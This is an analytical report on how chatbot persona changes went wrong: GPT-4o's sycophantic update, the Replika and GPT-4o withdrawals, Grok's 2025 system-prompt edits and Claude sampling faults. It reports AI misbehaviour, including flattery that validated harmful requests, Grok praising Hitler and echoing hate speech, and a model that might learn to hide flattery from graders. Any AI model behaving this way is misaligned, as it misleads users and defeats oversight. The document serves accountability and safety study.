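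The A/B test was a poor safeguard partly because its measures included thumbs ratings, which were also the source of the new reward signal. If training had taught the model to win approval at the expense of candour, those ratings would have made the new version look better. OpenAI concedes that the test lacked the right signals to show how sycophantic the model was.

OpenAI released the update because it did well in automated tests and A/B tests, even though expert testers were uneasy about it. The company later called this the wrong decision, and Willison considers it the biggest mistake of the episode. That seems right about this case, but it would be hard to turn into a general rule. The testers' complaint was vague, and a company that stopped every release that felt slightly off to someone would release very little. It would be more useful to turn a complaint like that into something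 the company could measure.

OpenAI assessed the update before release and it passed, so a law that only required such testing would have made no difference. A requirement to study whom the change could harm might have worked better, but only if someone had suspected that the new version would be more agreeable. OpenAI was trying to make the default personality more intuitive and effective, and an assessment built around that aim could easily have missed the flattery. It would have been safer to run a fixed set of behavioural tests on every update, whatever its purpose.

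Poor results on such tests also need to be grounds for blocking a release, as poor results on OpenAI's tests for malicious use already were. OpenAI used its work on hallucination and deception mainly to track progress, and it had no comparable formal process for checking whether a model was too eager to please.

### Harmful replies and the evidence of harm

The problem went beyond excessive praise. OpenAI says the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* says it endorsed harmful statements. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes an exchange reported by Bloomberg in which a user pretending to have an eating disorder asked for affirmations that celebrated hunger and dizziness, and ChatGPT supplied them.

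Examples like this show what the model could write, but not how much harm it did. The user in the Bloomberg example was only pretending to be ill, and we cannot infer from one exchange how often the model replied this way or whether the previous version would have done the same.

Estimating the harm would require the rate of such replies before and after the update, and some evidence of what people did as a result. OpenAI's two statements contain neither. The experiments on sycophancy make it likely that the update affected some users' judgements, but they don't show how many people it affected in less than a week, or how badly. The case is much stronger evidence about OpenAI's release process than about harm to its users.

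### OpenAI's promises and what followed

In its account of 2 May, OpenAI promised to announce updates to ChatGPT's models, "subtle" or not, and to explain their known limitations. It also said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process. It committed to treating hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible grounds for blocking a launch, even on qualitative evidence and even when the A/B test looked good. It also promised to let volunteers try versions early, in an "alpha" phase, but only "in some cases", and this promise is hard to check.

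OpenAI has since announced several small changes to its models' manner. In August 2025 it made GPT-5 warmer, with touches such as "Good question", and said that internal tests showed no rise in flattery, according to Fla, in *OpenAI updates GPT-5 for warmer, more approachable chat responses*. OpenAI's *Model release notes* for 22 January 2026 announced a new system prompt that gave GPT-5.2 Instant a more conversational personality. The next month the company announced an update to the same model's style, which Altman called "Not a huge change", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says ChatGPT update improves response style and quality*. Announcing such changes is clearly better than the practice of early 2025, although outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI also made others without announcing them.

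The explanations of known limitations are harder to find. The January entry describes the intended effect and where users can choose another style, but mentions no limitations and gives no measurements. A similar note in April 2025 would have been little help, because it would have described a more intuitive personality and given users no reason to expect flattery.

Evidence about a change sometimes came after its release. OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model on 3 October 2025 to respond better to people in distress. The *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (OpenAI, 2025), which contained safety tests comparing the update with the 15 August version, was not published until 27 October. The company said the update had cut unsatisfactory responses by 65–80%, so it was probably a good change, but people had been using it for more than three weeks before they could read the tests.

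The promise to block launches is the hardest to verify, because a blocked launch would not appear in OpenAI's release notes. The closest thing to a public test came in August 2026, when the company replaced ChatGPT's default models. In simulated conversations about self-harm, 9.9% of replies from the updated GPT-5.6 Sol broke OpenAI's policies, against 3.3% for the June version of the model it replaced. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) acknowledges that this increase was statistically significant. The company released the model anyway, because it had seen no increase in bad replies in online experiments, and said it would investigate why the two kinds of test gave different results.

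There are good reasons not to treat this as a repeat of April 2025. The simulated conversations were deliberately difficult and do not represent ordinary use. The new model also broke the policies less often than the May version, which did so in 14.8% of replies. The online experiments measured harmful replies as well as user satisfaction, and OpenAI published the conflicting results. Even so, OpenAI again gave live results more weight than a worrying offline one. A live experiment can miss an increase in dangerous conversations if they are rare, which is one reason to run difficult offline tests.

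OpenAI has since introduced alignment tests that can block a model, but it has described them mainly as a safeguard for more autonomous systems. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model had to pass a set of these tests before staff could use it widely as a coding agent. Its alignment results cover behaviours such as ignoring restrictions, taking unauthorised actions and misleading users about completed work. Deception was among the behaviours that OpenAI had promised to treat as grounds for blocking a launch, so this is some progress, but it does not establish that an excessively flattering personality would now stop a release.

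The company's more general descriptions of its safeguards do not settle the question either. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for the same model lists seven main points, on subjects such as hacking, jailbreaks and monitoring, and none concerns sycophancy or personality. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, sets out safeguards for research, internal use and public release. Its section on public release is about misuse and misalignment "at scale". Sycophancy could count as misalignment, but it does not appear in any of the section headings.

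OpenAI has also been inconsistent in publishing sycophancy test results. The GPT-5 report of August 2025 included sycophancy scores. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), which covers a later default model, reports results on safety, health, hallucination and bias but not on sycophancy. The report on the August 2026 models has no section on sycophancy either. OpenAI may still run the tests internally, and it did not strictly promise to publish the results.

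Both reports include a test of emotional reliance, but that is a different problem from sycophancy. A chatbot can encourage someone to see their friends and still tell them they were right in every quarrel.

### Measured changes in sycophancy

The GPT-5 report contains the clearest published comparison. OpenAI gave the models a fixed set of messages that could elicit flattery and scored the replies (lower is better). The latest version of GPT-4o scored 0.145, the fast GPT-5 model that succeeded it scored 0.052, and the slower reasoning model scored 0.040. In early A/B tests on real conversations, the fast model gave sycophantic replies 69% less often to free users and 75% less often to paying users.

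These figures compare GPT-5 with the GPT-4o of that summer, not the version withdrawn in April, so they do not show how bad the April update was. They do show that a company can measure a change in sycophancy before a full release, both with and without users, and how much a model's manner can change between versions even when nothing has gone wrong. If people learn to discount flattery, as Conlon and Schwardmann suggest, some would have kept discounting GPT-5's agreement even though it was more informative than GPT-4o's.

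However, a lower sycophancy score may not be purely an improvement, because OpenAI had used such a score as a reward signal when it trained GPT-5. *GPT-5s Are Alive*, a commentary on the release, accepts that subtle flattery is better in the short run than the obvious kind, but warns that training against the flattery testers can see may eventually teach models to hide it. As with the thumbs ratings, a measure used in training is a weaker check on the result. OpenAI's figures from real conversations are reassuring only if its graders can recognise the subtler forms of flattery.

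Another possibility is that the model has become less responsive to correction in general. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) compares how often models adopt a position when the user endorses it and when an outside source described as reliable does. Models that seldom defer to the user also tend to defer less to the source. A company could therefore improve its sycophancy score with a model that ignores good corrections. To rule this out, it would have to test how the old and new versions respond to both users and reliable sources.

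It is less clear whether chatbots in general are becoming more sycophantic. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), an audit of chatbots, gives the impression that by autumn 2025 more companies were strengthening the personal qualities that users had missed in GPT-5. Conlon and Schwardmann sent 60 standard opening messages to 102 models from 17 companies and found no increase in sycophancy over time. Their measurements are better evidence than an impression, but they cover only first replies to questions about economic decisions. An average across companies can also stay flat while individual products become sharply more or less sycophantic, and a version that lasts less than a week would hardly affect it.

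Their results also suggest that a simple test of this kind can give some indication of how a model affects people. In their experiment, chatting with the model drew people with opposite leanings together less on tasks where its first reply was more supportive. This compares tasks, not versions of a model, so it does not prove that the same test would predict the effect of an update. Even so, a sharp rise in supportive replies from a new version would be a good reason to delay the A/B test.

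## Personas changed or withdrawn: Replika and GPT-4o

Two cases show how people react when a company changes or withdraws a chatbot they have used for months or years. In February 2023 the maker of Replika, an app that provides an artificial friend or partner, stopped its chatbots from taking part in sexual roleplay. In August 2025 OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, brought it back after protests, and withdrew it for good six months later.

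### Replika in February 2023

*Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) reports that about half of Replika's users were in a romantic relationship with their chatbot. Subscribers paid about $20 a month, or $300 for life, for features that included erotic roleplay. Mozilla Foundation's *Replika* mentions complaints that the chatbots came on too strongly and even turned abusive.

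On 3 February 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered Luka, the company behind Replika, to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could reach sexual content. Luka had 20 days to comply or face a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover. It strengthened its age checks, but it also removed erotic roleplay for users of all ages in every country. The order applied only to Italy, so the wider removal seems to have been Luka's own choice.

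Luka didn't warn its users. PC Gamer's *A chatbot with roots in a dead artist's memorial* found no official communication or patch notes about the change, and people discovered it when their Replikas abruptly changed the subject. Users got confirmation a week later, second-hand, from the administrator of a Facebook group, according to *Why Replika chatbot stopped flirting with users*. The new filter also seems to have affected more than sexual content. Some users said it blocked ordinary affection, according to The Decoder's *Replika reveals a fundamental chatbot dilemma by censoring erotic chats*, and people on the free version, which never included erotic roleplay, also complained of changed personalities.

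On 24 March, seven weeks after the removal, Luka let users switch back to the old version, but only if they had joined before 1 February. Its chief executive, Eugenia Kuyda, acknowledged that for many users "this abrupt change was incredibly hurtful", according to Inquirer Technology's *AI chatbot company Replika restores erotic roleplay for some users*.

### What the Replika study measured

De Freitas and colleagues collected 12,793 posts from January and February 2023 in Reddit communities named after Replika, and used software to classify the tone of each. Negative posts rose from about 23 a day before 3 February to 141 a day afterwards. Positive posts also rose, from 24 to 60, although many of these were ironic or nostalgic.

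People were posting four times as much overall, so the share of negative posts is more informative than the count. That share rose by 11 percentage points. It fell by one point over the same weeks of 2022 and by four points around another Replika update, in June 2023, so neither the season nor a general dislike of updates is likely to explain the rise.

The evidence on mental health is more limited. Posts containing phrases such as "I want to die" increased from 4 to 63, or from 0.13% to 0.65% of all posts. Posts mentioning refunds increased far more, from 3 to 321. De Freitas and colleagues also read 100 posts that appeared to concern serious problems such as depression. Only 34 explicitly mentioned a mental health struggle, but in 32 of those the user blamed the change to Replika.

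The study can't show how many users suffered, because upset people are more likely to post and one person can post many times. De Freitas and colleagues acknowledge that it does not establish causation. They report that the negativity lasted nearly a month, but their data stop at the end of February, so it may have lasted longer.

They attribute the distress to "identity discontinuity", the sense that the companion is no longer the same individual. To test this, they asked 320 users of companion apps to imagine an update and rate, on a 100-point scale, how much they would mourn their original companion. The average was 51 if the companion became cold and rejecting, and 8 if nothing changed. An option to return to the old version lowered the 51 to 39. It also raised the 8 to 16, perhaps because being told they can go back makes people suspect that something has changed. Notices about trivial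 updates might unsettle users in the same way.

In another experiment, 302 users imagined an improvement. The rating was 14 for no change, 21 for better language skills, and 40 for a companion that could talk to thousands of people at once and be in love with hundreds of them. People may be bad at predicting how they would react to real changes, but these results are still a reason to assess upgrades as well as removals, because an engineer could regard either imagined change as progress.

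The research later appeared in *Nature Human Behaviour*, expanded to cover the launch of GPT-5 as well. According to Ru (2026), in *Identity Continuity in Long-Term Embodied AI Relationships*, the study covered 54,861 posts and seven surveys with 1,452 participants. Negative posts, talk of loss and wishes for the old version's return increased after both events.

### GPT-4o's removal, return and withdrawal

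When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in early August 2025, it made the new model the default and removed GPT-4o for most users. The company announced this publicly, so it was not a silent change under Abraham and Bucknall's definition. But the announcement came at the same time as the removal, which left users no time to prepare and no way to decline.

OpenAI reversed its decision within 24 hours after requests from paying customers, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*. It brought GPT-4o back as an option for subscribers and made GPT-5 warmer later that month. The following January, OpenAI (2026) said that some subscribers had needed more time to move work such as coming up with creative ideas, and that they preferred GPT-4o's "conversational style and warmth". It also said their feedback had shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which let users choose a tone and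 adjust the warmth.

The same announcement, dated 29 January, gave 15 days' notice that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on 13 February. OpenAI said that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. Thurrott's *OpenAI to Retire Several Older Models From ChatGPT in February* (2026) notes that only paying subscribers could choose a model, so that figure probably understates users' attachment to GPT-4o. OpenAI did not say what total the percentage was based on, but 0.1% of the billion weekly users that Conlon and Schwardmann report would be a million people.

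OpenAI had given users three months' notice before it retired GPT-5 on the same day. GPT-4o's users, who were the most devoted, got much less notice, although they had known since August that OpenAI wanted to retire the model. Developers could still use GPT-4o through the API. Under OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users*, organisations can also use some older models for a limited period after an upgrade. People who had settled for GPT-5.1 soon had to adapt again, because OpenAI removed that model from ChatGPT on 11 March, according to its *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.

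### Who protested, and about what

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English posts on X with the hashtag #keep4o from between 6 and 14 August 2025. About 27% of the posts expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion and 13% described depending on it for work; some did both. One user wrote of a character called Rui, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui."

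Lai also found that 52% of the 31 posts that called the change forced or imposed contained claims about users' rights, compared with about 15% of the other posts. Expressions of grief were no more common in those 31 posts than in the rest. The numbers are small, but they suggest that letting users choose between models might reduce protest and do little to ease grief.

The posts came from only 381 accounts, so they cannot show how common attachment was among ChatGPT's users. Attachment may also vary by country. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) found that 78% of the Japanese posts it examined expressed attachment, compared with 38% of the English ones. A company that consulted only English-speaking users before withdrawing a persona could badly underestimate the reaction.

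### Thirty disruptions compared

*Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) provides the broadest evidence, with 30 cases since 2023 in which a company altered or ended people's relationships with an AI companion. In 20 of them the company gave no adequate explanation beforehand, and in 22 it offered no practical help, such as a way to export conversations or temporary access to the old version.

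For 19 of the cases, Do and colleagues used software to look for signs of distress in 7.1 million Reddit posts and comments, from 90 days before each change to 14 days after it. They adjusted for trends in three unrelated communities. After an average disruption, the odds that a post expressed anxiety rose by 10% and the odds that it expressed suicidal thoughts rose by 11.5%, though the second figure's uncertainty range includes the possibility of no effect.

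The type of change mattered more. Some disruptions took away something people needed to continue the relationship, such as the model itself or a form of intimacy. The immediate change in the odds of suicidal expression was 46% worse after these disruptions than after others. For loneliness, the immediate change in the odds was 49% worse when the company offered no practical help than when it did. Poor communication had no clear immediate effect, but signs of depression later grew faster after poorly communicated disruptions than after others.

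These estimates are rough. The software matches word patterns, so it may have counted some talk of a companion's "death" as suicidal thinking. Do and colleagues selected many of the cases partly because users had complained, which probably makes disruptions look worse than they usually are. A company that offers an export tool may also be more careful in other ways.

Their framework is useful even so, because a company can apply it before making a change. It asks four questions:

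- Does the change remove something that sustains the relationship?
- Does it directly affect a vulnerable group, such as children?
- Will users know in advance what is changing and when?
- Will they get practical help?

Asking these questions about Replika in January 2023 would have exposed three serious problems, since the change removed a form of intimacy without warning or help. But the sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025 rates low in relational loss under the framework, because the model remained available. The framework is designed to detect the harm of losing a persona and can miss the harm a persona does while people are using it, so an assessment would have to cover both.

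### Corrections that hurt

Reducing one of the two harms can increase the other. Do and colleagues attribute half of the 30 disruptions they studied to safety, regulation or other outside rules. A company that exempted safety fixes from assessment would therefore exempt many of the changes that hurt attached users.

On 15 July 2026, new rules took effect in China that forbid AI services from inducing emotional dependence and ban virtual partners for minors. 凤凰网's *我的AI恋人，消失在这个夏天* (2026), a Chinese magazine feature on people who lost an "AI lover", describes how at least two large platforms removed the companions that users had built that same day. One of these users, a restaurant owner in her twenties, was planning dinner with her companion when she got an error message saying that it no longer existed. As with Replika, the regulator was particularly concerned about minors, and companies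 responded with a removal that also affected adults.

Attachment also makes a persona harder to correct later. The longer people use it, the more of them become attached and the more each would lose if it changed. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) lists traits that can do harm, including vulnerability to being withdrawn and a tendency to make users protective, although it presents the causal links as hypotheses. For example, OpenAI had found GPT-4o much more sycophantic than its replacement, but users' protests helped keep it in ChatGPT for another six months.

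Attachment doesn't prove that a persona is bad for people, and some GPT-4o users said it comforted them when they were depressed or anxious. But simply comparing harms before and after a change would perversely give a company a stronger case for keeping a persona the more its users depended on it. Companies should therefore assess a persona when they introduce it, before anyone is attached, and plan how they would withdraw it. If a persona later proves harmful, users' attachment should mostly affect how the company corrects it, and seldom whether it does.

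### Notice or immediate removal

Companies have given very different amounts of notice, and the best-known cases don't follow any obvious rule.

| Withdrawal | Notice | What users had afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Replika's erotic roleplay, February 2023 | None | The old version, after seven weeks, for earlier users |
| GPT-4o, August 2025 | None before the launch | The old model, within days, for subscribers |
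| GPT-4o, February 2026 | 15 days | Newer models with adjustable warmth |
| User-built companions in China, July 2026 | About 12 days | Screenshots, or selected chats moved to another app |

Giving users notice is courteous, and it may also reduce their sense of loss. Do and colleagues cite an experiment by Kim and others in which people who knew that an immersive AI interaction was about to end felt less loss than people whose interaction stopped suddenly. The most attached people benefited most. Notice also gives people time to save conversations or arrange other support.

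Advance notice does not prevent grief, however. Soulmate, another companion app, announced its closure about a week ahead, which let users say goodbye, but the researcher who interviewed them still found "deep grief", according to Scientific American. Anthropic kept three Claude 3 models available for two months after announcing their retirement in 2025, and admirers held a funeral for them, Platformer reports. More elaborate farewells might help more, but Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *"Death" of a Chatbot*, write that no platform has yet deliberately designed one.

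The argument for removing a persona quickly is that users remain exposed to it during any notice period. If it encourages self-harm or talks to children about sex, a transition period protects attached users from loss but leaves them and everyone else in danger. The persona may also be harming the attached users most. Notice gives them time to campaign to keep it, and gives new users time to become attached.

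How quickly a company withdraws a persona should depend on how urgent the harm is. If the persona poses an immediate danger, the company should remove it at once and explain why the same day. If the main worry is gradual dependence, the company can close the persona to new users immediately and phase it out for existing ones. Luka eventually took the first of these two steps, closing the old version to new users, but only after it had taken that version away from everyone.

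Often only one behaviour is dangerous, so the company can try to remove it and leave the rest of the character intact. This is difficult, as Replika's filter showed. Luka could have checked for unintended changes by comparing how the old and new versions answered affectionate but non-sexual messages. It could not easily have limited the filter to minors, because it had never reliably checked its users' ages.

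A company can offer refunds, copies of conversations and details of crisis services on the day it removes a persona, even if it does not keep the persona running for a transition period.

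## Grok's system prompt changes of 2025

Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, changed several times in 2025 because of edits to a few lines in its system prompt, whereas GPT-4o's flattery came from retraining and Replika's coldness from a new filter. Users of the social network X, which xAI owns, can tag Grok in a post and get a public reply, so an edit to its prompt affects everyone who reads the thread, not just the person who asked.

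### February: sources critical of Musk and Trump

In February 2025, X users asked Grok 3 who spread the most misinformation on the platform and read the reasoning it displayed with its answer. They found an instruction to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation" (Czopek, 2025, *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*). Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, confirmed the change and said an employee had made it "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation" (Fortune, 2025). He also said that the employee had come from OpenAI and that Musk was not involved. xAI reversed the edit after users pointed it out, but it is unclear how long it had been live.

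Removing the instruction may not have fully restored Grok's earlier behaviour. In early March, Euronews (2025) found that Grok named Musk without qualification. By April it no longer did, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025), although xAI said the prompt had not changed. The Decoder suspects that xAI was adjusting the model in other ways. Grok searches the web and X before it answers, so different search results might also explain the shift.

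Nobody measured how the February edit affected readers. But it withheld one side's evidence, and in the experiments by Rathje and colleagues, one-sided facts accounted for most of the change in opinions. Readers who never opened the displayed reasoning had no sign that anything was missing.

### May: an edit that bypassed review

At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, someone changed the prompt for Grok's replies on X. Grok began bringing up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa when people asked about a baseball player's salary or a picture of a dog. There is no evidence of such a genocide, and South African courts have called the idea imagined. Aric Toler, a *New York Times* reporter, documented the replies that day, and CNBC reproduced them. The replies stopped within a few hours, and many were deleted, according to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial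 AI*. xAI did not answer reporters for more than a day.

VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* reproduces xAI's eventual statement in full. xAI called the edit unauthorised and said that its "existing code review process for prompt changes was circumvented". It did not say who made the edit, how they avoided the review, or exactly what they wrote.

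The only available wording of the instruction comes from Grok's own replies, which described being told to "accept the narrative of 'white genocide' in South Africa as real" even when a question was unrelated. AI Futures Project's *Make The Prompt Public* warns that Grok could have made this up, though it fits the replies. The supposed instruction also urged scepticism towards mainstream accounts, which might explain why Grok, at about the same time, questioned whether the Nazis had murdered six million Jews. *Grok's Fixation on South Africa*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, says xAI blamed the Holocaust reply on the same unauthorised change. The dates fit poorly, since The Decoder dates that reply to 15 May, after the South Africa replies had stopped. If xAI is right, a line about one subject changed Grok's answers about another. A reviewer who read only the edit could easily miss such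 an effect.

Critics doubted that a lone employee was responsible. xAI had given a similar explanation three months earlier, and Musk himself had promoted claims like those in the replies. But the edit was so crude that it embarrassed the company within hours, which makes a planned campaign unlikely, though an impulsive order from someone senior remains plausible. The remedy depends on who was responsible, which the public evidence doesn't settle. Tighter access controls could stop an employee acting alone, but they would do little against an instruction from the people who control access.

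### July: old instructions return

xAI promised three safeguards after the May episode, less than eight weeks before Grok praised Hitler. It said it would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, so that the public could comment on every change. It also promised checks to stop employees from editing the prompt without review, and a team to watch Grok's answers around the clock and respond to problems that automated systems missed.

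Two changes came shortly before this. The first was deliberate and public. Musk had complained in June that Grok was "parroting legacy media". Over the 4 July weekend, xAI added instructions to the published prompt telling Grok to treat subjective viewpoints from the media as biased, and to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect" if it could substantiate them. The Verge reported the new wording on 7 July, before the worst replies appeared. Publishing the prompt disclosed the change but did not make anyone responsible for testing it first.

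The second change was an accident, according to the xAI statement quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, xAI updated code that fed into Grok and brought back instructions the company had retired. One described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Others told it to match the tone of the post it was answering, reply like a human and "keep it engaging". xAI said these lines made Grok put engagement ahead of its core values and echo hate speech already in a thread. In one reply Grok named Hitler as the best person to deal with "anti-white hate", and in others it called itself "MechaHitler".

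The update ran for 16 hours, until about 3 p.m. Pacific time on 8 July. xAI says it noticed the bad replies that morning, so Grok probably kept running for at least three hours after staff knew something was wrong. To find the cause, staff ran ablations, removing parts of the instructions to see whether the behaviour changed. xAI could have run similar experiments before release, but only if it had known which instructions the new code would load.

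The May safeguards had gaps that help explain the July failure. xAI had promised to review edits to the prompt, but a code change brought back the old instructions, so a reviewer who looked only for new prompt text would have found none. xAI did not say whether anyone had reviewed the code change, or why monitoring took so long to stop the replies.

The published prompts did not reveal the problem either. Willison reported in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* that the line about offending people appeared nowhere in their history. xAI may have retired the line before it began publishing prompts in May. Whatever the reason, outsiders who relied on the published files could not have known that Grok was using it. Willison called the manual process for updating the files inadequate and suggested that xAI publish new prompts automatically whenever it deployed them.

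Critics also questioned whether the old instructions were the whole cause. According to Techdirt's *Grok Becomes 'MechaHitler,' Twitter Becomes X*, the deliberate edit of early July probably contributed. Musk first said that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts", but some of the antisemitic replies appeared without clear context or prompting, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk blames user prompts for Grok's wave of anti-Semitic posts*. On 12 July, Musk wrote that he had spent hours trying to fix the problem through the system prompt, but that too much "garbage" was coming from the underlying model, Maginative (2025) reports.

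These explanations are compatible, because the retired instructions may have triggered behaviour that the model's training and the new prompt had already made more likely. xAI's ablations are the most direct evidence, but outsiders cannot repeat them without the full instructions Grok was using.

Poland said it would report xAI to the European Commission, and Turkey blocked some of Grok's content. The later European and British investigations, however, centred on Grok's image functions.

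### The Grok 4 fixes

xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July, the day after it had taken Grok's replies offline, and soon had to correct two more faults. When someone asked for its surname, the model searched the internet and sometimes found the "MechaHitler" meme. When someone asked what it thought about a controversial subject, it searched for what Musk or xAI had said.

Nobody appears to have told Grok 4 to search for Musk's views. According to The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views*, its prompt included an instruction to find sources representing all sides. The model had most likely learned that it was connected to xAI and that xAI was connected to Musk, and used his views to guide its answers.

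On 15 July xAI announced that it had edited the prompt to correct both faults. Willison (2025) quotes the new instruction that Grok's responses "must stem from your independent analysis" and not from the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. xAI also instructed Grok not to trust outside sources about its own identity. It published both edits and later added a few words to one of them, so it seems to have been working partly by trial and error.

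The faults lasted at most six days, assuming the edits worked. They came with a new model and its search tool, not from a careless prompt edit, so a rule covering only prompt edits would have missed them and could also have slowed the correction.

### Measuring the effect of the prompts

Publishing the prompts let outsiders measure some of their effects. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* describes a test in which reporters used the API to run Grok with prompts from different dates. They asked it 41 political questions from NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago.

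Under the 16 May prompt, Grok declined to say whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016. Under the July prompt that permitted "politically incorrect" claims, it said the data suggested the left was associated with more violent incidents. By 11 July, xAI's updates had moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half of the questions, mostly about government and the economy. According to FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025), about a third had moved to the left, mainly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination.

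A company could run this test quickly and cheaply before releasing an edit, to check whether it changed answers in unintended ways. An internal test could also avoid two weaknesses of the reporters' version. The reporters could not include instructions that xAI had never published, and answers through the API may differ from those in the public product, as they did in the study of Grok 4's scores for a piece of pseudo-science.

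xAI also kept changing its mind about the wording. It removed the permission to be politically incorrect after the Hitler replies and restored it on 15 July. Without dated prompts, outsiders would have struggled to connect changes in Grok's answers with edits like these.

### The published prompts in 2026

xAI does not appear to have kept the published prompts up to date. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades AI companies on safety, gives December 2025 as the date of the last update, on evidence collected up to 3 June 2026. SourcePulse's *grok-prompts*, a page that tracks the GitHub files, also showed no change for six months at the end of May.

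xAI may have left Grok's prompts unchanged during those months, though that seems unlikely given that it had edited them several times within two weeks the previous July. Outsiders cannot tell whether the company left a prompt unchanged or changed it without publishing the new version, which is the main weakness of files that a company updates by hand.

xAI is still more open than most of its competitors. Of the nine companies in the Index, only Anthropic and xAI had published system prompts for their deployed chatbots. In April 2026 Willison called Anthropic the only major AI lab to do so, which suggests that he no longer counted xAI. In July xAI released the code for Grok Build, its programming tool, including the prompts. Willison (2026) notes that it arrived as a single upload, so it did not show how the prompts had changed over time. It also concerned a different product from the chatbot.

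Even in 2025 the published files seem to have left out prompts that could affect users' feelings and beliefs. 404 Media's *Grok Exposes Underlying Prompts for Its AI Personas* reports that Grok's website accidentally revealed instructions for a romantic companion called Ani, a therapist and a conspiracy theorist. The conspiracy theorist was supposed to convince users that a secret global cabal controlled the world. The Index's list of the prompts xAI had published mentions none of these personas. The experience of Replika's users suggests that an unannounced edit to a companion like Ani could hurt people even if it didn't change Grok's political answers.

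A complete archive of prompts would have limits too. Tech Policy Press' *Making AI Safe Requires More Than Constraining Its Instructions* points out that a prompt shows what a developer wants a model to do, but not what it will do. The AI Futures Project, which wants governments to consider requiring companies to publish their prompts, accepts that a company with a careful plan to manipulate opinion could do so through training instead of the prompt. It therefore also wants companies to publish the specifications they use in training, with penalties for lying and protection for whistleblowers.

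Outside scrutiny of system prompts is still worthwhile because companies rely on these prompts for safety. In its risk management framework, xAI (2025) lists system prompts among its safeguards and says it uses them to tell models not to deceive users. Deleting a line from a prompt could therefore remove a safety measure without changing the model itself.

### What a duty to assess could have prevented

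The five changes went wrong in different ways, and an assessment before release would have helped with only some of them.

| Change | What went wrong | What might have prevented it |
|---|---|---|
| February edit | An employee changed the live prompt alone | Software that rejects edits without a second person's approval |
| 14 May edit | Someone bypassed the review | Approval software that staff cannot bypass |
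| Early July edit | xAI chose wording that may have encouraged extreme replies | Tests comparing answers under the old and new prompts |
| 7 July code update | Retired instructions returned | An automatic comparison of the approved prompt with the one in use |
| Grok 4 release | The model searched for its identity and opinions | Questions about both before release |

A duty to assess would have been most useful for the early July edit, because xAI made it openly and had time to test it. In May, the duty would have helped only if the deployment software had blocked any prompt without a recorded assessment and approval. xAI already required a review, and a person willing to bypass it would presumably have skipped an impact assessment too.

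That software would also have to check the complete instructions the model receives, including any that other code adds. Otherwise it could approve a harmless prompt while the live system used a different one. Similarly, the files xAI published did not include the lines the company later blamed for the July replies.

Technical enforcement cannot determine who should have the final say. If xAI's leadership had wanted the February or May edit, the company's own approval system would have let it through, and outsiders could have challenged it only if it had been published or reviewed by an outside assessor. Enforcement also needs an exception for emergencies. A sensible one would let staff restore the last approved prompt immediately, without a new assessment. xAI responded to both the February and May edits by restoring the previous prompt.

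## Sampling, effort and length defaults in Claude

A chatbot's answers depend partly on settings that have little to do with its character or opinions, such as those that control how the software picks each word, how long the model reasons before answering, and how much it writes. In September 2025 and April 2026, Anthropic published detailed accounts of changes at this level that made Claude worse. Anthropic had tested or reviewed most of these changes beforehand, so they are useful evidence of what testing can miss.

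### How a model picks the next word

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every candidate token a score. The software turns the scores into probabilities and uses them to draw one candidate at random. A setting called temperature, written T, controls how strongly the draw favours high scores. The probability of a candidate with score z is exp(z/T) divided by the sum of the same exponential for all candidates.

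Suppose three candidates have scores of 2, 1 and 0. At T = 1 the exponentials are about 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11. The first candidate's probability is therefore 7.39/11.11, or 67%.

| Score | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 87% | 67% | 51% |
| 1 | 12% | 24% | 31% |
| 0 | 2% | 9% | 19% |

The scores are the same in every column (some columns add up to 101 because of rounding). When a provider lowers the temperature, the model becomes more predictable. Raising it makes the model more varied and more likely to pick a poor word.

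Many systems also use top-k selection, which samples only from the k highest-scoring candidates. With k = 2 and T = 1, the third candidate above drops out and the other two get 73% and 27%. This prevents the occasional absurd word, provided the software finds the right candidates. If a fault dropped the best candidate and kept the other two, the second-best word would come up 73% of the time.

### Three server faults in 2025

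A similar problem affected Claude in August 2025. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traces several weeks of complaints to three separate faults, one of them in top-k selection.

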